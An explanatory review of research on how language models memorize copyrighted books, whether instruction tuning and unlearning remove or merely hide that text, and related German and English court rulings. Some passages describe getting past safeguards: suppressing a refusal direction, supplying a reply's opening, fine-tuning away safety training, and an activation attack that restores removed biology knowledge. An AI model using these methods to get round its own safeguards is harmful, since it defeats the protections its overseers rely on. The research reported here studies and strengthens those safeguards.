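Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3. They drew 100 at random and chose the other 100, which included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who had sued Meta.

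The researchers took 100-token stretches of each book, starting a new one every ten characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping stretches for *The Great Gatsby*. For each stretch, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. As in Hayes and colleagues' work, this calculation takes one pass through the network per stretch.

The researchers counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. To reach that, a model must give the correct token a probability of about 87% on average, 50 times in a row. They then worked out how much of the book these passages cover:

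coverage = (characters inside at least one extracted passage) / (characters in the book)

The table shows coverage for two books when the minimum probability is higher than 0.1%.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
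| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on both books. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, and none of the models had memorized more than small fragments of it. At the 50% level, the small Pythia model covered more of the novel than Llama 3.1 70B did, although larger models usually memorize more.

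An average over many books hides this variation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, and its coverage of most of the 200 books was below 2%. Yet it had memorized all of *1984*, and more than half of the novel is in passages it would complete at least one time in four.

The study has the negative controls that Liu and colleagues' work on commercial models lacks. The researchers ran the same procedure with Llama 3.1 on four books from 2025, which the model can't have seen. In one, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the only passages that counted as extracted were the copyright notice and some popular quotations. The most probable of the roughly 62,000 other passages was about 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. The researchers also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The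 procedure identified extracted text in four small parts of the book, which appear to be famous quotations, including a passage from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

As the researchers lengthened the prompts to as many as 800 tokens, coverage of Coates's book and of *Beloved* rose and then began to level off. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of Coates's book, but it could not reproduce some sections however much of the preceding text it received.

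Every prompt in this test came from the real book, so high coverage does not mean that a model can recite the book from start to finish. A model that continues its own output can drift away from the original after one mistake. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of chapter one of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book. Their method was deterministic, so the copy was not the best of many random attempts.

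The tests covered only models that continue a text, because the method doesn't suit chatbots, which reply to a text instead of continuing it. The results therefore show what was in the weights before instruction tuning, but not what remained afterwards.

### The 405B model at each stage

Liu and colleagues tested both versions of the larger Llama 3.1 405B, then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version on Murakami's novels, as they had done with the commercial models. They scored the model on the same books at each stage using bmc@5, the disputed measure that counts matches as short as five words.

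| Stage | bmc@5 | Longest span reported |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0% | 2,680 words |
| After instruction tuning | 10.5% to 24.5% | Not given |
| After fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% | Not given |

Liu and colleagues conclude that alignment hides memorization rather than removing it. The table broadly supports this, but the initial fall from 92.0% is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't describe how they prompted the base model. The main experiment used plot summaries with an instruction to expand them, and a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions. If the researchers gave it pages of the novel to continue, part of the fall comes from the change of prompt. If they used the summaries throughout, the fall is much better evidence of what instruction tuning did.

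The second step is easier to interpret because the fine-tuned model worked from summaries and the instruction-tuned one presumably did too, as GPT-4o did before its fine-tuning.

These figures don't show how much of any one book the model lost or regained, because 92.0% is the base model's highest score and the others are ranges. If the same book had the top score at each stage, fine-tuning reversed about 83% of the drop in its score. Other books may have recovered more or less.

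Llama's span lengths are missing, so its lowest restored score, 49.7%, could reflect mostly short matches, as similar scores did for some books with the commercial models. Its highest, 80.3%, almost certainly includes long recitation, because whenever a commercial model scored above 75% on a book, it also produced at least one run of 198 words or more.

The base model's 2,680 words can't be due to chance either. The figure's caption doesn't specify whether they came from one output or from several that the program joined. But even with joining, GPT-4o never exceeded 41 words on any of the 81 books before fine-tuning.

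The instruction-tuned Llama's scores may not be due to chance alone, and it may still have been reproducing fragments of some books. Its lowest score, 10.5%, is close to the 11.1% that fine-tuned commercial models averaged when writing about an unrelated book. But its highest, 24.5%, is well above GPT-4o's highest score before fine-tuning, 15.3%.

These scores also suggest that the model was not refusing, since a model that declined every request would score close to zero. Llama was probably writing its own version of each scene, as GPT-4o did. The comparison therefore measures the effect of instruction tuning as a whole, and refusal training may have contributed little to the drop.

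The same fall and recovery occurred with two French novels, although the fine-tuning data was entirely in English. This helps to answer the objection that fine-tuning on novels merely makes a model's phrasing more like that of published fiction, because training on English prose would do little to help a model guess a French novelist's stock phrases.

### Nine public-domain books on the 70B model

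Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, made a similar comparison with Llama 3.1 70B, the model that had recited *Harry Potter*. They used nine books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly public-domain works. They gave the model 500 tokens of a book, compared the 30 tokens it produced next with the book's text, then moved 30 tokens along and repeated this to the end of the book.

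Their main score is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens that two passages share divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two combined. It ignores word order, and identical passages score 1.

The base model had a median score above 0.4 on five of the nine books, including a perfect 1 on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. It scored below 0.2 on the other four. Two of those were added to Project Gutenberg after Llama's training cutoff, and the other two are obscure, with a total of two ratings on Goodreads. The instruction-tuned model scored close to noise on all nine.

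The researchers then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model on passages from 43 other Gutenberg books. With 500 passages, its scores on the five well-known books rose noticeably, and *Alice* reached about 0.9. Its scores on the other four test books stayed low. If fine-tuning had simply made the model better at guessing how old books continue, those scores should have risen too. The four books are a small negative control, which the Murakami experiment lacked. In a later test on 32 books, scores also stayed low for all five books added after the cutoff.

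The prompts in this study changed between the first two stages. The base model got the raw text, while the instruction-tuned model got it in a conversation format, with a system message and a user message. Like ChatGPT in 2023, the instruction-tuned model may have replied to the passage instead of continuing it, so some of the drop could disappear if it were given the raw text. The change in format can't explain the recovery, because the model used the conversation format both before and after fine-tuning.

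Copyright refusals probably don't explain the drop, because *Alice* is in the public domain. Models sometimes refuse to reproduce public-domain books, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but Ma and colleagues don't report how often Llama refused. They conclude that instruction tuning mainly changes how the model interacts with users and has much less effect on what it has memorized.

Overlap scores need careful interpretation, as one odd result shows. When the models had to generate whole books from their openings, the instruction-tuned version scored highest on the two books added after the cutoff. Ma and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may bring out memorized newer material. It seems more likely that the score reflected common vocabulary, which any long piece of fluent English shares with a book.

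### Suppression or partial forgetting

Instruction tuning could have changed only how the model responds to a prompt and left the memorized passages intact. Or it could have damaged some of those passages, because it adjusts the weights that store them.

Much of the text clearly survived instruction tuning. Neither study's fine-tuning data included the tested books, so the model can't have learned *Alice* from 43 other books, or a French novel from Murakami. The text it recited after fine-tuning must already have been in the instruction-tuned weights, even though its ordinary output showed little sign of it.

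It is less clear whether all the text survived. Recovery fell short of the base model's level in both studies, as it had in Nasr and colleagues' earlier test of Llama 2. The shortfall could again be due to forgetting or leftover suppression, but fine-tuning may also have caused some of it.

Ma and colleagues also gave the base model the same fine-tuning, and its scores barely changed, apart from a slight dip with the smaller set of examples. So the fine-tuning probably didn't cause much of the shortfall, which leaves real forgetting, remaining suppression or a mixture of the two.

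They also measured how much fine-tuning had changed the instruction-tuned weights. Only about 14% of the weights changed by more than 1%, and about 0.15% changed by more than their original size. The larger changes were concentrated in the network's earliest layers. These limited changes were enough to bring the text back, which fits the suppression reading well. But this doesn't show that suppression is confined to a few easily identified weights, because 0.15% of 70 billion weights is still about 100 million, and the researchers used a fine-tuning method that allows only certain kinds of change.

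Even if some forgetting occurred, the fall in recitation would exaggerate it. Suppose a base model gives each correct token of a passage a probability of 0.99, and instruction tuning lowers this to 0.97. The chance of reciting 50 tokens exactly falls from about 61% to 22%, and for 200 tokens it falls from about 13% to 0.2%. In an exact-match test, the longer passage would seem to have almost disappeared, although the model still strongly favors the correct token at every point.

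A more direct test would apply Cooper and colleagues' method to both versions of Llama. Researchers would give each version the same 50 tokens of raw text, with no conversation format, and compare the probabilities each assigns to the next 50 tokens of the passage. If the probabilities were nearly equal, instruction tuning had barely changed the model's ability to reproduce the passage. If the instruction-tuned version's probabilities were lower, researchers could fine-tune it on other books and measure how far they rose again. The weights are public and the method takes little compute for a single book, but none of these three studies reports the comparison.

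### How refusal works inside a model

Researchers have also studied refusal by looking at a network's internal activity. They mostly used harmful requests, such as asking how to commit a crime, so applying their findings to copyrighted text is an inference.

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A "direction" is a particular pattern of change across that list. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), compared a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests and found one direction that largely controlled whether it refused. Chat models stopped refusing many of the 100 harmful requests in a standard test set when the researchers suppressed this direction, and refused harmless requests when they added it.

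The models then produced many of the answers they had refused to give, so safety training had not removed their ability to produce them. If copyright refusals work the same way, training a model to refuse could leave its memory of a chapter unchanged.

Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarizes two findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues distinguished a direction for recognizing that a request is harmful from one for refusing it. Some prompts that bypass refusal affect only the second direction, so the model complies even though its activations still mark the request as harmful.

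*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that the internal signs of harmfulness became clearer as a harmful reply grew longer, even though the model kept writing. Researchers inserted the special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn into the reply, and the signs appeared mainly at these tokens and much less in the generated words.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) is the closest of these studies to the copyright question. It compared 11 sets of refusals and found that each had its own direction, but adding any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused, which suggests a shared core. Refusals based on content policy were more similar to safety refusals than to replies where a model lacks an ability or needs more information. A copyright refusal looks like a content-policy refusal, so it may well share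 much of the mechanism that Arditi and colleagues found. Researchers would need to test copyright requests to confirm this.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues compared base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma and found that safety training mostly affected the first few tokens of a reply. This resembles the case in which a model rarely starts a passage but, once it has started, continues almost as easily as before. It also helps explain why supplying the opening of a reply can get past a refusal.

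Training in stages can reduce this shallowness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard form of safety training with a staged one. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe reply, the staged version suppressed the text about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one. Models trained in stages were also less likely to produce unsafe text when someone supplied the start of the reply.

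If companies trained copyright refusals to the same depth, a model might stop reciting a novel even when a tester supplied the first paragraph. Its probabilities would be lower throughout the passage, much as if the text had been partly removed from the model. Supplying an opening would then be less useful for distinguishing suppression from removal, and researchers would have to rely more on fine-tuning or on comparison with a model that was not trained on the book.

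## Removing a text from a model, and never training on it

Fine-tuning on other books brought back much of the text that Llama 3.1 had stopped reciting after instruction tuning. This should not have worked if the model had lost the text or had never learned it. Researchers have studied both cases, by trying to make trained models forget chosen material and by training models without it.

### Making Llama 2 forget Harry Potter

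Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to remove J. K. Rowling's novels from Llama 2 7B Chat without retraining it from scratch. The obvious method, reversing ordinary training by lowering the probability of each correct next word in the novels, gave poor results. Predicting most words in a novel depends on knowing English, so penalizing "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" mainly damages the model's knowledge of how people introduce themselves. When a word does depend on the novels, the model may switch to another answer from them, such as "Hermione" instead of "Ron".

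The researchers therefore looked for a replacement for each word, namely the one that a model unfamiliar with the novels would predict. They combined two sources:

1. GPT-4 listed names and expressions from the novels with generic substitutes, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". The researchers put about 1,500 of these into the text and recorded the original model's scores for each possible next word.
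2. They trained a copy of the model further on the novels. If the copy scored a word higher than the original model did, the word was probably specific to Harry Potter.

The combined score for each candidate word was

score = g − 5 × max(0, h − g)

where g is the original model's score after the substitutions and h is the extra-trained copy's score on the real text. Suppose "Ron" has g = 4 and h = 9, while "her" has 3 for both. "Ron" drops to −21, "her" stays at 3, and "her" becomes the replacement. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model to predict the replacements when it read the real text. This took about one hour of computing on a single graphics chip, compared with more than 184,000 for Meta's original training.

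The probability that the model would continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" fell from 22% to zero. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model described him as a British actor, writer and director. Its score for familiarity with the novels, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its scores on general tests dropped only slightly. However, it still named Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich released the model so that others could look for more leaks.

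Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, found that the altered model still knew a lot about Harry Potter. They suspected that the familiarity score overstated how well the method worked, because a high score requires words from the novels and the training had taught the model to avoid those words. On short-answer trivia questions about Harry Potter, the altered model did slightly better than the original. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activations also picked out the right answers to easy questions equally well for both models.

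Fine-tuning the altered model on 8,000 sentences from the first three novels brought its familiarity with the series close to the original model's. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the trivia results, since 8,000 sentences are about a tenth of the series and could have retaught the model many names and events. Neither study measured verbatim recitation, so although we know the model retained much of the plot, we don't know how many of Rowling's sentences it could still reproduce.

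A model can get a low familiarity score even without a change to its weights. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tested guardrails, such as prompts and filters, as a substitute for unlearning. One of its examples of "correct unlearning" is a reply from Llama 2 Chat to a sentence about Hagrid, denying that it had ever heard of him or his magical creatures.

### Retraining on part of the removed material

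Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids teaching the model the answers again:

1. The tester collects facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. The tester applies an unlearning method to all of them.
3. The tester divides the facts at random into five groups and retrains the model on four.
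4. The tester asks the model about the fifth group.

Suppose the four groups contain the founding year of the World Health Organization, and the fifth contains the year of an unrelated treaty. Retraining on the first fact can't teach the model the second. If the retrained model gives the treaty's date, and answers similar questions correctly far more often than it would by guessing, the dates must have been in its weights all along. Unlearning probably gave the model a general tendency to get such questions wrong. Retraining on some of the answers weakens that tendency, so the model starts getting the other questions right too.

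Deeb and Roger also define what full removal would mean. If Y is the answer to a question, θ is the model's weights and U is the unlearning method, then the method has removed the answer when

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

I stands for mutual information, how much one thing reveals about another. The equation means that even someone who could read the weights perfectly would be no more likely to guess the answer than someone without them.

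They tested three methods on Llama 3 8B. One lowered the probability of the unwanted text while training the model on other text, another (called RMU) scrambled the model's internal activity on the chosen subject, and the third trained the model on wrong answers. To measure how much came back, they calculated

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

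For facts Llama learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Much of the knowledge survived even when the researchers made RMU so strong that the model's accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%.

The 88% somewhat overstates the share of knowledge that survived, because the questions were multiple choice and guessing among four options gets 25% right. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 70%. That is 45 points above guessing, compared with 55 for the original, so about 83% of the advantage over guessing returned, which barely changes the conclusion.

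As a control, Deeb and Roger used randomly generated birthdays of invented people. A model that had never learned any of these birthdays went through the same retraining on four groups of them and scored at most 31.2% on the fifth group. The retraining therefore taught it little or nothing about the birthdays it hadn't seen.

Unlearning also worked best on the birthdays, which the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to what guessing would give. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, studies that fine-tune a model on a text and then remove it will overstate how well unlearning works. The CoTaEval benchmark did this with news articles, so unlearning's high rank there may not hold for books in a model's original training data.

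Failing to recover information does not prove that it was removed, because a method might hide each fact separately, so that exposing some facts does not expose the rest. Deeb and Roger tried a version of this by storing birthdays in the first half of a network, then training only the second half to hide some of them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. They acknowledge that hiding might work differently in models not built for the purpose.

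Deeb and Roger tested only short facts, but the same test would suit a novel well. A tester could retrain the unlearned model on some chapters and see whether it recites the others. A few short matches would mean little, because chapters share characters and style, but nobody can work out 100 consecutive words of chapter nine from chapter two.

### Unlearning methods since then

Later attacks have also recovered supposedly removed knowledge. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that retraining on harmless data undid two recent methods. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), describes an attack by Łucki and colleagues that removed certain directions from the model's internal activity without changing its weights. Accuracy on a set of biology questions returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning was about as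 robust as safety training, and that both mostly hide knowledge.

Some unlearning methods are close to refusal training. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) sorts unlearning methods into three families, one of which trains the model to reject questions about the chosen subject. Of the other two, methods that push the model's outputs away from the unwanted text hold up better when someone retrains the model on the same subject, while methods that scramble its internal activity hold up better against unrelated fine-tuning. A model that withstands one kind of retraining may therefore fail against the other.

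The method in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) does better on Deeb and Roger's test. It targets minor components of a model's internal representations, which other methods tend to leave alone. The researchers compared versions of a model with and without this targeting at points where both seemed to have forgotten equally well. After retraining on part of the material, the version with the targeting recovered less of the rest on both datasets. The comparison is fair, but recovering less than another unlearned model doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone.

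### Comparing with a twin that never learned

Any language model can learn a novel by training on it, so the relevant evidence is how quickly an unlearned model relearns the text. Suppose the model can recite a chapter after 50 steps of fine-tuning on it. This could mean that the chapter was still mostly in the weights, or that any model of this size learns a chapter in 50 steps.

A twin model with the same design and the same training data, except for the novel, settles the question because it handles English and other fiction about as well. If the twin also needs around 50 steps to learn the chapter, the unlearned model had no head start. If the twin needs 2,000, the unlearned model had kept a good deal of the chapter.

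Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used such twins to test unlearning under ideal conditions. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and its twin on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the twin's output probabilities on text in both languages, until their outputs were almost identical. No real unlearning method could expect to do better, because it would have no twin to copy. A company that had one would use it and not need unlearning.

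The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the twin did. The researchers also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the twin, and it relearned Korean about as slowly as the twin. They found the same pattern when the skill to remove was multiplication and division. Two models can therefore give nearly the same output probabilities while one still has the supposedly removed ability in its weights.

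This result also suggested a better method. Lee and colleagues first applied ordinary unlearning to a model, then trained a fresh network to imitate its outputs, which is called distillation. The fresh network learned the old one's visible behavior, but mostly didn't pick up the abilities that unlearning had only suppressed. In some tests it relearned the removed skill almost as slowly as a model trained without it.

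Distilling into a completely fresh network costs a lot, so they also tried damaging the old weights and repairing them by imitation:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

The parameter α sets how much of the old network to destroy, and β sets the size of the noise. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and required 60% to 80% as much computation. The researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data as unwanted, whereas filtering would require checking all of it.

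This is the strongest evidence so far that unlearning can do more than hide what a model has learned. But it comes mostly from small models, and the tests used a language and arithmetic rather than the text of a book. The imitation step also works only if the first model has stopped reciting the text, because otherwise the new model would learn the text by imitating it. For the largest commercial models, removing one novel this way would be very expensive, even at 60% of the cost of retraining.

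An unlearned model should relearn a text at the same speed as a model that was never trained on it, neither faster nor slower. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with retrained ones. With faces, the unlearned models recovered more of the forgotten category than the retrained model learned, which suggests they had kept hidden knowledge. With handwritten digits they recovered less, but they may have become harder to train.

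### Paired models and filtered training data

Commercial companies don't publish twins of their models, but academic researchers have built some. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of open models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Both models in a pair were trained on the same general text, but one was also trained on extra material, including passages from Project Gutenberg books and Wikipedia. The researchers randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also deleted 7,540 documents that already matched the extra material, so they knew how often each passage occurred.

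Because the choice was random, differences in how well a model remembers the passages come from the number of copies, not from the writing itself. A single copy had very little effect. For obscure Gutenberg books, a test based on the largest model's probabilities was only slightly better than chance at distinguishing passages included once in the training data from those left out (a score of 0.539, where 0.5 is chance). With 64 copies, the score was 0.996. A given number of copies had less effect in the larger training set.

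The number of copies needed to detect memorization depends on the test. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough for the 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller dataset to give the passage a measurably higher probability. A test of exact recitation showed no difference until there were 16 copies.

Models can also forget text on their own as training continues. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-weight model showed no signs of having memorized them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than if they had been spread throughout. The researchers therefore suggest putting sensitive material early in training. They describe their tests as a lower limit on memorization, so a more sensitive test might still find some.

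Wei, Godbole and colleagues then tried to turn the largest model into its twin. They took the passages that had appeared 256 times in its training data, used three unlearning methods to remove half of them, and checked whether the model retained the other half. A perfect method would make the model treat the removed passages as the twin did and leave everything else unchanged. All three methods brought the model closer to the twin, but they also damaged its memory of the passages it was supposed to keep. A company that tried to remove one author's novels might likewise weaken the model's knowledge of similar books.

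*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined how durable a model's ignorance is when the material was never in its training data. To keep certain knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of a model, the researchers filtered its training data with a list of keywords. The stricter version of the filter deleted every document that contained at least two of the keywords, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase, which reduced the share deleted there to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% of the total computation.

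The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each, using filtered data for some and unfiltered data for others. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject and no worse on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps. Other researchers had usually needed no more than a few hundred steps to undo safeguards added after training.

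An even simpler experiment distinguished hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the biology. One of the models had learned the biology and then received "circuit breaking", a treatment that scrambles internal activity on a chosen subject. That model quickly regained its knowledge, while the filtered models learned nothing about the subject. Much the same happened in the Llama experiments, where fine-tuning on other books restored the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* but did not make the model reproduce books it had never seen.

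O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of facts with multiple-choice and similar questions, but a model might fail those and still recite a sentence from its training data. Filtering also didn't stop the models from answering well when the prompt included a scientific abstract with the answer in it, much as ChatGPT could repeat a parody it had not been trained on.

### Completing a passage that was left out of training

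Leaving a book out of the training data takes more than deleting its file. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages and looked for 50-token sequences that a model could complete exactly from the first 25 tokens. Their main model, with 1.6 billion weights, completed about 150,000. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

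The researchers repeated this with stricter filters. The strictest deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, which removed about 31% of the training data. The new model still completed around 1% of the sequences.

The researchers searched the original data for near-copies of some of the surviving sequences and found them for each one. One sequence came from a genealogy website that repeats nearly the same sentences on many pages, changing details such as the surname, nationality and year. Most of the sequences that survived the strictest filter were predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals.

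The 40% figure shouldn't be applied to novels. The model had to reproduce only 25 tokens, half the usual minimum for extraction, and web pages contain a lot of standard wording. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with another open model, OLMo 2 1B, and noted that many of the memorized sequences were software licenses and other boilerplate. A long passage of original prose has far fewer natural near-copies. But famous novels have some, in reviews, study guides, fan sites and badly scanned editions, and a search for exact matches with the publisher's text will miss many of them.

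Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also showed that a model can learn a text deliberately disguised in its training data. They took a text of about 250 tokens that was too recent for the models to have seen, and created up to 2,000 versions of it, replacing about half the tokens in each with random ones. No version contained a readable copy, but different words survived in different versions, so together they contained the whole text. After fine-tuning on them, even a model with half a billion weights could complete the original word for word, although a search of that training data for long matching passages would have found none.

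These results complicate the use of a twin. If a company deletes its file of a novel and retrains, the new model may still recite a well-known page learned from quotations. An unlearned model that recited the same page would match this twin, yet the novel's author would have good reason to object. A useful twin has to be trained without the near-copies and quotations too. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues similarly conclude that even perfect unlearning of a chosen set of documents may not stop a model from producing a particular passage. A company that needs to keep the passage from users may still have to filter the output.

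## Courts in Munich and London on whether a model is itself a copy

A refusal or filter that stops a chatbot from reciting a song prevents a copy from reaching the user. If the model's weights are also a copy, that copy remains on the company's servers. In November 2025, two courts ruled a week apart on whether a model's weights were a copy of works in its training data. The High Court in London ruled that an image generator's weights were not, while Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) ruled that the weights of two OpenAI language models were.

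### Nine song lyrics in GPT-4 and GPT-4o

GEMA, the society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on all nine.

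GEMA's lawyers asked for the lyrics of each song by title, then for the chorus and the first and second verses. With GPT-4o, they used custom chatbots with web search switched off and an instruction describing the chatbot as an expert that knows all song lyrics. The replies contained the lyrics in recognizable form, with some changes.

OpenAI argued that its models store no particular training texts. It said that their parameters reflect patterns from all of the training data, and that word probabilities arise only when a model processes a prompt. On this view, "memorization" means only that some prompts lead to outputs identical to training text. OpenAI also said that it adjusts the weights after the main training to prevent unwanted outputs, and that GEMA had provoked the lyrics by trying its prompts several times.

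To show that users can cause such outputs, OpenAI gave the chatbot a riddle in thirteen parts. One answer was another word for "without breath" (*atemlos*), and another was six times six. Together, the answers included two lines from "Atemlos" and two from another of the songs, "36 Grad". But the riddle led the model to the lyrics one word at a time, so the words came from the prompt, as they did when Cooper and Grimmelmann had ChatGPT repeat their *Star Trek* parody. The court thought the example helped GEMA, whose prompts were nothing like the riddle. It also found the lyrics too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance.

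GEMA's instruction about the expert may have made the chatbot more likely to reproduce Grönemeyer's lyrics, but it could not have supplied them. The instruction would matter more in a dispute about how often ordinary users get lyrics.

After finding that the models contained the lyrics, the court had to decide whether containing them counted as reproduction under German copyright law. The law covers any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. A sound recording qualifies even though people need a machine to hear it. The EU directive behind the German rule covers copies "by any means and in any form".

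The court held that it was enough that the model could generate probable sequences of tokens that recognizably reproduce the lyrics. Nobody had to identify a separate block of data containing each song. The court compared the model with a progressively stored JPEG, which scatters the information for a picture through the file, and with an MP3, which is still a copy even though it discards part of the sound. This test is close to the scholarly definition of memorization, and the court cited Cooper and Grimmelmann's essay.

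It remains unclear how much of each song the models contained. GEMA claimed that they contained the complete lyrics and that random sampling had caused the errors in the outputs, while OpenAI pointed out that the outputs were inconsistent. Token probabilities would have been better evidence, and OpenAI's developer interface could report them. But GEMA's claim covered the lyrics "in whole or in part", so the court could rule for GEMA without settling the question.

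### Separate orders for the model and its outputs

LG München I ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its language models and, separately, in the chatbot's replies. A perfect output filter would satisfy only the second order. Each violation of either order can lead to a fine of up to €250,000.

OpenAI told the court that nobody could yet make a model unlearn a particular text, and gave this as a reason it couldn't completely prevent such outputs. That limitation also makes the first order very hard to obey without withdrawing or retraining the model. GEMA replied that OpenAI could train on data without duplicates or buy licenses.

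OpenAI might also be able to comply by moving the models out of Germany. It ran them on servers across Europe, including some in Germany, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the order as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany. The lyrics' owners could still sue in another EU country, where the same directive applies.

The court also rejected a defense based on the EU exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works to analyze them. It held that the exception covers copies made while preparing training data but not copies that stay in the model. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) therefore reads the judgment as allowing training that doesn't lead to memorization.

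The case is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) described it as still under appeal in August 2026. In the meantime, GEMA can enforce each of the two orders if it provides €200,000 in security.

### Six melodies in Suno's music generator

The same Munich chamber ruled on July 31, 2026 against Suno, an American company whose program turns a text prompt into a song. This time GEMA sued over the music rather than the lyrics of six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and, again, "Atemlos". Suno had trained its models on millions of YouTube recordings, among them all six songs.

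GEMA's testers entered the original lyrics, a musical style and a title, and repeated the prompt until the output resembled the song. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that this took 176 attempts for "Atemlos", 124 for "Big in Japan" and between 4 and 14 for each of the other songs.

The prompts contained much of each song, which raised the question of whether they had also supplied the melody. According to an analysis of the judgment by Conventus Law, a legal publisher, the court found that lyrics affect which syllables fall on stressed beats but do not determine the shape of the melody. People can set the same words to entirely different music, so a matching melody had to come from the model.

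Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the matches by repeating its prompts. The court correctly replied that repetition doesn't change the model's weights or probabilities. But a lucky match is more likely over 176 attempts than in one, and a short tune is easier to match by luck than hundreds of words of prose. GEMA could have measured this with a negative control, by entering the lyrics of songs released after Suno's training and checking how close the best of 176 outputs came to the real melodies. The court didn't require a control. It held that one matching output per song was enough, refused to appoint an expert and compared the notes itself. The missing control matters little for a song that took four attempts. For "Atemlos", the court found that the output reproduced both the melody and the way the composition builds, which makes luck less plausible.

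Suno's other main argument was that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court answered that GEMA's claim covered only six songs, and relied on research linking memorization to how often a work appears in the data. Sag describes the same unevenness in which works a model memorizes.

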